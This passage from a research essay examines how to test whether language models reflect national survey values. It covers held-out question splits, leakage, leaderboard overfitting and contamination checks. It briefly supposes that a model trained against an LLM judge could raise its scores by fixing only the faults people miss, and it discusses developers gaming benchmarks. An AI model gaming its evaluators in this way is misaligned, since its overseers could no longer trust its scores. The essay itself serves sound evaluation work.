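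Human data of the right kind is rare, as a comparison of these studies shows.

| Study | What the model produces | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, Reddit test | A verdict on a post | None from a defined population |
| Adilazuarda and colleagues | A label, offensive or not | Labels on texts in each language |
| Shen and colleagues | A choice between two actions | 27 people checked 90 of the actions |
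| Huang and colleagues | A choice among four actions | 47 people in the US took both tests |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | A prediction of a user's choice | People checked the material only |
| Han and colleagues | A rating of a reply | 681 people, with questionnaire scores |

Only the offensiveness labels cover many cultures, and the people who label a dataset of Arabic comments may differ from those who answered the WVS in Iraq and Jordan. Among the studies in the table, only Huang and Han's has both survey answers and behaviour from the same people, and it recruited them online. A developer who wants to show that a model acts on Indonesian values would probably have to collect the data, for example by asking a sample of Indonesians to answer the survey and give advice on the same problems as the model.

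### When behaviour becomes the target

A behavioural test, like a survey, loses its independence when developers optimise for it. Nie and colleagues designed their four profiles with the game's measures in mind. Their results are still informative because they did not train on game data, but a developer who tried fifty profiles and published the one with the best game score would have turned that score into a target.

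Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, argue for testing what models do under realistic pressure rather than what they claim they would do. Their benchmark has 904 scenarios on subjects such as honesty and manipulation, many with several turns of conversation or simulated tools. They have published the scenarios, so a developer could train on them as easily as on the WVS, and their public leaderboard of 24 models adds to the incentive to do so.

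Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, scores the conversations. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with people's on 50 of them, but it often gave different reasons. Its agreement with the human majority on which faults a response had was only 0.11 by F1. Petrova and Burden suggest that unclear criteria or the way they collected the human ratings may partly explain the low agreement. The disagreement about reasons may matter little as long as nobody optimises for the scores. But if a developer trained a model to score higher, the model could do so by fixing only the faults that people don't see.

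## Choosing which survey items to hold out

Few developers will have human data for a behavioural test, so most will defend a tuned score with held-out items, which are survey questions they did not use for training, prompt design or model selection. These items are stronger evidence the more they differ from the training data, because a model can get similar items right by copying answers it was trained on.

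### New respondents

In the weakest split, the developer holds out people but trains on every question, as in WorldValuesBench. The model can then do well by memorising one set of percentages per question and country. If 45% of the Kenyans in the training data chose some answer, about 45% of the held-out Kenyans probably did too.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) predicts a person's answer to each question from the average answer of everyone else, which contains no information about that person. Across 1,567 participants, these averages had a mean correlation of 0.415 with each person's real answers, compared with 0.350 for a language model's predictions.

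A result on new respondents means little until the model beats simple prediction rules. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) sets up several such rules for the World Values Survey (WVS). One predicts the most common answer in the respondent's country. Another uses the answers of people with the same demographic details, or of a broader group if no one matches. The paper fits the rules on half of the respondents and tests them on the other half.

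Hiding scattered answers is a weak test because a system can predict them almost as well without the wording of the questions. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) used 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions from the General Social Survey, reduced to agree or disagree. Their system combines a language model's encoding of each question with what it has learned about each respondent and year. On hidden answers, it had a 0.868 probability of ranking a random "agree" above a random "disagree", where guessing would give 0.5. Matrix factorisation, which uses only patterns in the table of answers, scored 0.856.

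### New countries

Holding out countries prevents the model from memorising their percentages, but it can still give the average of the other countries or copy a similar one. The medium-GDP countries that Cao and colleagues held out include Czechia, New Zealand and Peru, and their training data included Slovakia, Australia, Ecuador and Bolivia. Their African test is stricter, because they trained on no African country. (Nigeria and Morocco are in both test groups, so the two results are not independent.)

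The stricter test made little difference. On questions from the training data, the tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.881 in the African countries and 0.890 in the medium-GDP ones. A model that had mainly learned how people anywhere answer each question would show the same pattern. Eren and colleagues tested their prompt optimiser only on held-out countries, so the same doubt applies to their results.

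### Random questions

Many developers would next hold out a random fifth of the questions. This is weaker than it sounds, because surveys usually ask several questions about one attitude and people answer them alike. Suppose five questions ask how justifiable divorce, abortion, homosexuality, euthanasia and sex before marriage are, and that countries' average answers to any two of them correlate at 0.6 (an invented figure). A model that has learned how Indonesians answered the other four doesn't need to know anything about their views on abortion. If every pair of questions correlates at r, the best linear prediction from k of them explains this share of the variation between countries in the held-out question:

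k r² / (1 + (k − 1) r).

If every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.6, one related question explains 36% of the variance in answers to a held-out question, and four explain 51%. Four questions on an unrelated subject, with all correlations at 0.1, would explain 3%.

A random split almost always leaves some of a held-out question's neighbours in the training data. If a held-out question has four neighbours and each question has a 20% chance of being held out, the chance that all four are held out too is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

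Ziaei trained on the question about divorce and tested on those about homosexuality and wife-beating, which use the same "justifiable" wording and ten-point scale. After preference training, Qwen's accuracy rose from 9.9% to 47.6% on homosexuality and from 18.5% to 62.8% on wife-beating. These two questions account for about nine tenths of its total gain on the six test questions. With supervised training they account for all of the gain, because accuracy on the other four fell slightly on balance. A random guess on a ten-point scale is right 10% of the time, so the untuned Qwen did no better than chance on homosexuality. Training may mainly have taught it which end of this scale people use, an even simpler shortcut than inferring one attitude from another.

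Researchers sometimes deliberately give the model questions related to the ones they hold out. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a Taiwanese respondent's answers to 28 questions and asked for that person's answers to 14 others. They call the 14 "genuinely unseen", but they chose the split so that each had at least one related question among the 28. For example, a model predicting someone's trust in political parties could use that person's answers about trust in other institutions.

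The simpler baselines show how much the related answers matter. Always giving the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time, and a statistical model that used only demographic details reached 47.0%. Another that also used the 28 answers reached 58.3%, although it was a different kind of model, which may explain part of the difference. The best language model reached 52.1%. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, the language models averaged 23.3%, against 56.1% for the statistical model, despite having three related answers in the prompt. So language models don't always make good use of related answers, but when those answers are in the prompt, a high score can't rule out that the model relied on them.

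Removing questions is a much harder test than removing answers. When Kim and Lee removed random questions entirely, their system's score fell from 0.868 to 0.701. They also describe a stricter check, designed for predicting answers in years when a question was not asked. In this check they remove whole modules, because survey designers tend to add and drop questions by module.

### The nearest-neighbour baseline

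A developer can check how much of a tuned model's score could come from similarity between training and held-out questions by comparing the model with a simple baseline. For each held-out question, the baseline finds the most similar training question and copies the country's answers to it. If the tuned model does no better than the baseline, its score is no evidence that it learned anything beyond how to match similar questions.

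Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested a version for individuals. Their program turns each question and possible answer into a sentence, represents the sentences as vectors, and picks the answer whose vector is closest to that of an answer the person has already given. They compared it with three language models on two surveys, one about automated vehicles and one about light electric vehicles such as scooters. They revealed 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers.

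On the automated vehicle survey, every language model beat the rule. On the other survey, the models clearly beat it in only three of nine comparisons, and in none when they were given just 20% of the answers. The researchers note that only the first survey's data are public, so the models may have been trained on them. Automated vehicles are also a more widely studied subject.

The rule for matching held-out questions to earlier ones needs care, because a model can too easily beat a bad rule. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* matched 22 new questions to earlier ones by shared words. This paired four questions about how often people travel with one about how often they attend religious services. The model's predicted averages correlated at only 0.37 with those of the matched questions, which suggests that it was not just repeating them. But the crude rule still ranked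 the questions by how much people disagreed better than the model did.

Cao and colleagues also tried a nearest-neighbour rule, which scored 0.541 on trained questions in the medium-GDP countries. That is implausibly low, because the nearest neighbour of a trained question should be the same question in another country, and Slovaks' answers ought to predict Czechs' answers better than that. A usable rule has to match the direction of the scales and the number of options before it copies answers.

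### Whole topics

The remedy for correlated questions is to hold them out as a group. Factor analysis finds these groups by identifying questions whose answers rise and fall together across respondents, and the developer assigns each question to the group it is most strongly correlated with.

Splitting by the survey's own headings is easier but can separate related questions. Ziaei puts the question about the importance of God under values, which was in the training set, and the question about confidence in churches, mosques and temples under social trust, which was in the test set. Whichever method a developer uses, it helps to publish each held-out question's highest correlation with any training question.

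Cao and colleagues split the questions by topic. They trained on questions 1 to 163, validated the model on the questions about religion and ethics, and kept the political questions, 199 to 259, for the final test. Validating and testing on separate topics is good practice, because any question used to choose a model becomes a target. The split doesn't fully separate the topics, though, because question 71, on confidence in the government, is in the training set.

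The table gives similarity to the human answers before and after tuning.

| New in the test | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Distilled Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries | 0.650 → 0.881 | 0.768 → 0.858 | 0.716 → 0.816 |
| Medium-GDP countries | 0.657 → 0.890 | 0.781 → 0.877 | 0.731 → 0.851 |
| Political questions | 0.585 → 0.777 | 0.749 → 0.770 | 0.654 → 0.777 |
| Political questions and African countries | 0.589 → 0.783 | 0.759 → 0.773 | 0.756 → 0.827 |
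| Political questions and medium-GDP countries | 0.584 → 0.784 | 0.770 → 0.781 | 0.746 → 0.861 |

Both Llama models did much worse on new questions than on trained questions in new countries. The Instruct model scored about 0.89 on trained questions in new countries and about 0.78 on the held-out political questions, on which it did no better in the 46 countries it had trained on than in new ones. Training on up to 150 other answers from Indonesia apparently helped it little with the political questions there. The base model gained 0.09 or more on trained questions but only 0.01 to 0.02 on political ones.

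Cao and colleagues write that new questions tend to be harder "across all models and settings". But in five of six comparisons within the same group of countries, the three distilled Qwen models they tuned scored higher on the new questions than on the trained ones. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the models did worse on the new questions in all six.

Part of the confusion comes from comparing raw scores on different questions. The 14B Qwen was already better on the political questions before any tuning, so they may have been easier for it. Comparing gains is fairer, and the 14B and 32B versions gained less on new questions, while the 7B version gained more.

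With a topic split, a model can still rely on broad national traits. If it has learned that a country is devout and distrustful, it can guess a good deal about the country's politics, which is arguably real knowledge of the country. The model can also benefit from practice with the survey format, which is not knowledge of the country.

### Another survey, another format

A different survey has different authors, wording and subjects. Cao and colleagues tested their WVS-trained models on Pew's Global Attitudes questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct's score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 in ten countries from the training data and from 0.613 to 0.755 in the medium-GDP countries. Vicuna 7B started higher and gained less, rising from 0.690 to 0.725 in the first group and from 0.668 to 0.709 in the second.

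Memorised WVS answers can't fully explain these results. But the results don't show how much the model learned about countries, because Cao and colleagues don't report Pew results for the wrong-country control or the base model, and they chose Pew partly because its format resembles that of the WVS.

Two surveys can also ask nearly the same thing. Suh and colleagues looked for overlap between their training questions and OpinionQA by comparing embeddings of the question texts, and they counted two questions as identical if their similarity exceeded 0.87. This method finds duplicates but can miss different questions about the same attitude. Their training data include 70 questions from a survey round on gender and leadership, and OpinionQA has 68 from an earlier round on the same subject. The 44 OpinionQA questions about guns are a better held-out set, since none of the training rounds was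 devoted to guns.

The other test used the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. Tuning closed 49% of the gap between Llama 2 7B's untuned score and the sampling limit on that survey, compared with 47% on OpinionQA. The similar result on a different survey is encouraging, but a skill unrelated to any group's opinions would carry over just as well.

The strictest option is to change the format, as a good behavioural test does. Even then, the model can rely on stereotypes about the country named in the prompt. If no human data exist for the new format, a developer can at least reverse the options or put the same question on a different scale.

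### A leak through the description

Keeping a question out of training doesn't help if its answer gets into the prompt some other way. Ziaei described each respondent partly by how traditional they were and how far they leaned towards self-expression, using two WVS indices, each computed from 12 survey questions. Two of the six test questions, on homosexuality and on men as political leaders, feed into the self-expression index, so for those two questions the prompt contained some information about the answer the model had to predict.

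Ziaei measured how much this trace could help by adding the respondent's self-expression level to a rule that predicts each country's most common answer. This raised the rule's accuracy by 7.0 percentage points on political leaders and 1.7 on homosexuality, compared with 0.1 on wife-beating, which is not in the index.

Two training questions, on religion and divorce, are also used to calculate the indices, so the model may have learned to treat the description as a clue to the answer.

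Recomputing accuracy without the two affected questions gives the following.

| Model | All six questions | Four unaffected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, survey preference training | 57.9% | 64.2% |
| Tulu 3 70B, untuned | 49.7% | 58.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, survey preference training | 53.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, untuned | 38.4% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 61.4% |

The ordering of the models stays nearly the same, though Ziaei reports that it is unchanged. The tuned Tulu stays first and both tuned models still beat their untuned versions, but GPT-4o overtakes the tuned Qwen. Tulu's gain from tuning also shrinks from 8.2 points to 5.5.

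The smaller gain can't be attributed entirely to the leak, because the two dropped questions were also harder than the rest and one of them shares its format with the divorce question. Isolating the leak's effect would require rebuilding the descriptions without the two questions and rerunning the test, which Ziaei did not do. A developer can avoid the problem by tracing every index in a prompt back to the survey questions used to build it before choosing the test items.

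### How many questions are enough

Six questions are far too few. Ziaei's test contains 10,000 answers. If they were independent, the tuned Tulu's accuracy of 57.9% would have a 95% margin of error of about one point. The published interval runs from 52.0% to 63.8%, about as wide as it would be with 270 independent answers. The interval is this wide because Ziaei resampled the 71 combinations of country and question, and a model tends to do uniformly well or badly within each combination.

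Even that interval is probably too narrow for a claim about survey questions in general, because results for one question are similar across countries. The tuned Tulu's accuracy ranges from 39.5% on political leaders to 88.0% on the importance of family. If we treat the six questions as a random sample, a rough 95% interval for its accuracy on new questions is 37% to 80%.

Comparing two models on the same questions usually helps, since a hard question lowers both scores, but it helps little here because the gain varies so much between questions. Ziaei gives an interval of 13.7 to 15.4 points for the gain from Qwen's preference training, but that interval applies only to the six questions tested. The gains on single questions range from −1 to 44 points, with a standard deviation of about 20. With six questions, the interval for the average gain on other questions runs from about −6 to 36 points,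 so the average gain there could be zero.

A margin of error of d points requires about (1.96 × s / d)² questions, where s is the standard deviation of the gain between questions. If s is 20, a margin of 5 points requires about 61 questions, which is also the number of political questions that Cao and colleagues held out. A margin of 2 points would require about 384, more than the whole WVS contains.

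Questions on one topic also count for less than their number suggests, because a model that gains on one will probably gain on the others. If the gains on questions in the same topic correlate at ρ and each topic has m questions, then n questions are worth

n / (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

independent ones. With two topics of about 30 questions and a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), 61 questions are worth about 15.

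Holding out a whole topic keeps related questions out of the training data, but results from only one or two topics may depend more on those topics than on the model. The developer can avoid this by training the model once for each topic, leaving that topic out, and averaging the results, though this takes more computing. Cao and colleagues list 13 topics in the World Values Survey questions they used, so 13 training runs would test every question on a model trained without any questions from its topic.

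### Controls for a held-out gain

To claim that tuning taught a model something general about a population, researchers need to show a gain on held-out questions. If the score rises only on the training questions, the model has memorised them. But a held-out gain isn't enough to prove the claim, because skill at answering surveys also carries over to new questions, topics and surveys.

Much of the gain that Suh and colleagues measured on OpinionQA for the chat version of Llama 2 7B required no knowledge of anyone's opinions. The same was true on the General Social Survey, which was not in the training data. Assigning equal probability to each answer option would have achieved three quarters of the improvement on that survey.

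A developer who reports a held-out gain should therefore report these results on the same held-out questions:

- The score when the prompt names the wrong country.
- The scores of an even guess and of the untuned base model, which show how much of the gain comes from repairing the spread of answers.
- The score of a nearest-neighbour rule with properly matched scales.
- The score of real people. *Plausible but Not Valid* compares one part of its human sample with the rest and finds a ceiling of about 0.83 on its overall score, so a model at 0.80 would be close to the limit.
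- An interval that treats questions, or preferably topics, as the unit, with the gain on each topic listed separately.

The developer has good evidence that the model can predict a country's answers if the gain on new topics is clearly larger with the right country's name than with the wrong one, and the model also beats the nearest-neighbour rule. These results are not good evidence that the model holds or acts on that country's values.

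## Keeping held-out items usable over time

A held-out item stops being useful once developers or their models have learned its answer. They can learn it from published survey data or, even without seeing the item, from the scores an organiser sends back.

### Learning answers from scores

Suppose an organiser keeps 100 yes/no survey questions secret and scores each submission by how many of its answers match the majority answer in Indonesia. A developer who knows nothing about Indonesia submits 200 sheets of random answers. About 92 of them score above 50. Those sheets average about 54, so their answers are right slightly more often than wrong. For each question, the developer then picks the answer that most of those 92 sheets gave. The combined sheet scores about 80, but it would score only about 50 on 100 new questions.

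The winner's curse explains only part of this, because the best single sheet would score about 64. The rest comes from combining the information in many scores. A sheet combined from 20 random ones scores about 60, and one combined from 1,000 scores about 97.

Blum and Hardt (2015) call this a boosting attack in *The Ladder*. The false gain grows roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of items. Picking the best of k unrelated submissions gains only about √(log k / n). Light rounding doesn't stop the attack, which still works when scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 10 percentage points for 100 items.

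A developer who tries a change, keeps it if the held-out score rises and then tries another is accumulating feedback from the held-out items. An automatic prompt optimiser does this by design. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst working this way on pure noise. The data had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables that were unrelated to the label. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the best 500. The resulting classifier was right over 63% of the time on the held-out examples, though no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new examples.

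### Reporting less

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the reusable holdout, limits how much each reported score reveals about the held-out items. For a survey, their Thresholdout algorithm would compare a model's scores on a public set and a secret set of items. If the scores differ by less than a set threshold, the organiser reports only the public score, so the developer learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, the organiser reports the secret score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the organiser needs new secret items.

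Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, every reported score is within τ of its true value until then, even if the developer chooses each model in response to earlier reports. In the simpler version of the result, the number of secret items has to be of the order of

B × ln(m/β) / τ²,

where m is the number of models tested. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, testing many more models requires few extra items, as long as few of those models overfit.

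The constants in the full bound are too large for surveys, though. For 100 models, a budget of 5, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% certainty, the bound requires about 28 million items, while wave 7 of the WVS has 290 questions. The survey's many respondents don't reduce this requirement, because they only make the human percentages more precise, and the developer is learning the answers to particular questions. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and Thresholdout still prevented overfitting in their simulation with looser settings. An organiser with 100 items can therefore use the method, but without the proven guarantee.

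The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's mechanism, is simpler. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the example with 200 random sheets, only about six would set a new best even with no margin, so the developer would have those six useful sheets to combine instead of 92. Blum and Hardt tested the mechanism against the boosting attack with 4,000 hidden labels. Scores on an ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance.

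Their proof limits the error to a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where n is the number of items and k the number of submissions. For 100 items and 200 submissions, that expression is 0.46, so this guarantee, too, is of little use for a small survey, though the mechanism may still help in practice.

One version of the Ladder sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If two versions of a model differ on 10 of 100 questions, the margin is about 3 points, so the Ladder would not report a real improvement of 2 points. This is a small loss, because a 2-point improvement on 100 questions is hard to distinguish from luck anyway.

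A developer can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The safest final ranking uses items that have never produced feedback, as *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends for the machine learning competition site Kaggle. Kaggle already ranks the finalists on a separate part of its test data. A survey organiser could similarly use one set of items for feedback during development and another for a single final test.

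### How much damage repeated use has done

Repeated use has done less harm to some well-known test sets than this theory might suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had been testing models for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

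Each point of improvement on the old test sets went with about 1.7 points on the new set for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models barely changed. If developers had overfitted to the old images, later models should have gained little on the new ones. On ImageNet, the accuracy of the early model AlexNet fell from 56.5% on the old set to 44.0% on the new one, and that of the best model on the old set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

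Blum and Hardt likewise found little overfitting in a Kaggle competition with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. They suggest this is because an analyst who only checks whether the latest model scores well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder's rule, and so learns little about the held-out data from the scores.

This is reassuring for survey leaderboards where people submit a few models and look at the ranking, but less so for automated prompt search, which can use every small difference in score. Survey test sets are also much smaller. The new ImageNet set has 10,000 images, while Cao and colleagues held out 61 political questions. By the √(k/n) rule, the same number of submissions could inflate a score on 61 questions about 13 times as much as a score on 10,000 images.

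### Survey answers in the training text

A model may also have been trained on the survey answers before anyone tests it on them. Researchers republish the public WVS data in forms that are easier to train on. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), for instance, released its processed questionnaires and data splits on GitHub. Even a study's held-out split can therefore end up in the training data of later models.

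To test whether a model has memorised benchmark text, an evaluator can give it the start of an item and check whether it produces the rest word for word. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives an example from a mathematics problem. If a model completes "Jerica is" with "twice Louis' age", the problem was very likely in its training data. For a survey, this test can show that the questionnaire was in the training data, but not that the results were, because many websites print the questions without the results. To test for the results, the evaluator has to ask the model for the percentages.

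Sampling error allows a stricter test of whether a model has seen a survey's results. Suppose a survey interviews 1,000 people in a country and half of them agree with a statement. The published figure estimates the share of the whole population that agrees, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A model that knew the country perfectly but had never seen the survey would typically miss the published figure by about that much. If a model comes within 0.2 points on question after question, it must be reproducing the sample, including its sampling error. Questions with very uneven answers need care in this test because their sampling error is much smaller.

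A pass on either test is weak evidence that a model has not seen the data, since a model may be able to reproduce the fact that about half of Indonesians agreed but not the exact percentage. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no method of detecting contamination to be consistently reliable. They also describe a test in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, and some commercial models filled it in correctly. That test would work poorly on surveys, because the missing option on a scale from "very happy" to "not at all happy" is easy to guess.

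Preventing leaks is more dependable than detecting them. Keeping items secret protects survey benchmarks more than mathematics benchmarks. Testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers means sending the developer the questions. A developer who sees a mathematics problem can solve it, but to learn how Indonesians, for example, answered a survey question, it would have to pay for its own survey.

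Delayed release gives the same protection temporarily. The people who run wave 8 of the World Values Survey in each country get the data before the public does. An organiser working with them could test models during that period and publish the scores when the data come out. Models trained later could have seen the data, but the first scores would remain valid. Restricting the data to approved researchers protects the items for longer but makes the scores harder for outsiders to check.

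### Audit tests in schools

American schools faced a similar problem when officials began judging them by pupils' test scores. Teachers had a reason to prepare pupils for one particular test, so researchers checked the gains with a second test, called an audit test, that nobody had prepared for.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district. The district used one commercial test, Test C, until 1986 and then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools. Scores are in grade equivalents, where 0.1 is about a month of schooling and 3.7 was the national median for pupils of this age.

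| Mathematics test | Median school's score |
|---|---|
| Test C in 1986, its last year of use | 4.25 |
| Test B in 1987, its first year | 3.7 |
| Test B in 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C again in 1990 | 3.83 |

By the district's own results, the schools had fully recovered from the change of test, but on the old test they were about four months behind their 1986 score. Preparation had probably inflated the 1986 score too, so the lower score doesn't show that pupils knew less mathematics than in 1986. On up-to-date national norms, the 1990 result for Test C drops to 3.7, about six months below Test B.

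The results for reading were less clear. Scores on Test C also fell by about four months between 1986 and 1990, but the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990 because scores on Test B had hardly risen since 1987.

Some pupils took another version of Test B, with new questions in the same style, and their scores were within a month of their official results. Others took a test with the same content but a different format, including open-ended questions. After the researchers adjusted for its difficulty by trying it out in other districts, these pupils scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading. New questions in the old format had not revealed the problem, so a survey organiser who replaces the items but keeps the multiple-choice format could miss a similar one.

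*Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the evidence for this kind of inflation is thin and rests largely on one unidentified district and unidentified tests. The objection is fair for the study by Koretz and colleagues, who had promised the district confidentiality. But other comparisons use named places, such as Koretz's example of Kentucky, described in Education Week (2008). Fourth-grade reading scores there rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with low stakes for schools.

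The most recent comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), found that across many states between 2009 and 2024, two-year gains on state tests exceeded those on NAEP, the audit test, by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. But because NAEP tests only a sample of pupils, its two-year trends had a reliability of 0.49. In some cases, an estimate from bias-corrected state results was closer to the true NAEP trend than NAEP's own figure. A small secret set of survey items is noisy too, so an organiser may do better to keep the public score and use the secret items to estimate how inflated it is.

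The comparison between schools and models breaks down in several places:

- Models can memorise a whole questionnaire. The pupils did as well on new questions in the same format as on the official ones, but a model trained on the exact items might do much worse on new ones.
- A mathematics test comes with correct answers. Every new survey item needs interviews in every country that the benchmark covers.
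- An organiser can keep an unchanged copy of an open-weight model and run it on each new set of items. If its score falls, the new items are harder, a possibility that Recht and colleagues could only infer from their results. Nobody can bring back the third-graders of 1986.

### Old items and new ones

Survey answers collected before late 2022 are free of chatbot influence. Most of WVS wave 7 was collected before then, although the final version includes fieldwork in India from 2023, according to the European Values Study. But any recent model may have trained on these answers. New questions avoid that problem, but chatbots may have influenced the people who answer them.

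Wave 8 of the World Values Survey (WVS) will supply many of the new answers. It began in January 2024 and was planned to run through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. In Europe, the WVS and the European Values Study have agreed to collect data jointly in 2026 and coordinate the release (European Values Study, 2023). The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* reports that the first country began interviews in December 2025 and that others would follow during 2026.

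Many wave 8 questions repeat earlier ones, and the survey reuses their translations to keep answers comparable, as *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) explains. Repeated questions can help test whether a model is reciting old results. Suppose 45% of a country agreed with a statement in wave 7 and 52% agree in wave 8. A model that answers 45% may have memorised the wave 7 result, or it may have learned about the country from older text.

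Repeated questions are a weak test where opinion has hardly changed, because the old figure is still nearly right. With 1,000 respondents in each wave, the standard error of a change is about 2.2 percentage points, so only changes of more than about 4 points are clearly real. To show up-to-date knowledge of a country, a model should be more accurate than the wave 7 figures on the questions where opinion did change.

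A third option is to find unpublished questions that people answered before late 2022, which would avoid both problems. National survey teams and polling companies may have some in their archives, but the supply can't grow, and each published result uses some of it up.

| Items | Could be in the training data | Could reflect chatbot influence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published wave 7 items | Yes | Hardly | High scores may come from memory |
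| Old questions asked again in wave 8 | The questions and the old answers | Yes | The old answers are often still nearly right |
| New secret items | Not unless they leak | Yes | Each set needs new interviews |
| Unpublished items from before late 2022 | Probably not | No | Few exist, and nobody can make more |

The best held-out items depend on what the developer claims. If the claim is that a model can predict what Indonesians think today, opinions influenced by chatbots still count, so new secret items are the best test. If the claim is that a model fits values people held independently of AI, the test must use the older answers, and unpublished ones are much better evidence than those from wave 7.

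Interviewing the same people before and after chatbots became common can help show how much chatbots influence survey answers. Mark Boukes is doing this in the Netherlands, where some respondents take part in 2012, 2020 and 2026, according to his project page, *World Value Survey*. If their answers changed faster after 2020 than before, and mostly towards the answers chatbots give, chatbot influence would be a plausible cause. The pandemic and other events of those years could also have changed people's views, so it would help to know which respondents use chatbots.

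An organiser who tests models regularly could rotate secret questions. They might collect answers to 180 questions on 12 topics, use four topics a year, and publish each set after its last use so that outsiders can check the results. Rotating whole topics keeps a published question from revealing a related secret one. The organiser would run a few unchanged models on every set to measure how the sets differ in difficulty.

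Each test of the public items could also include some secret ones. The Institute of Education Sciences describes a project to develop school tests of this kind, called "self-monitoring assessments". If a model gains 10 points on the public items and 2 on comparable secret ones, most of its public gain probably doesn't extend beyond the public items.

Rotation is expensive because people in every country have to answer each new set. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports a grant of £1 million to run the next WVS wave in the UK alone. Adding secret questions to a survey that is already going ahead would cost far less. Wave 8 lets the investigators in each country add up to 40 questions of their own, which is enough for a small secret set if they agree to delay publishing the answers.
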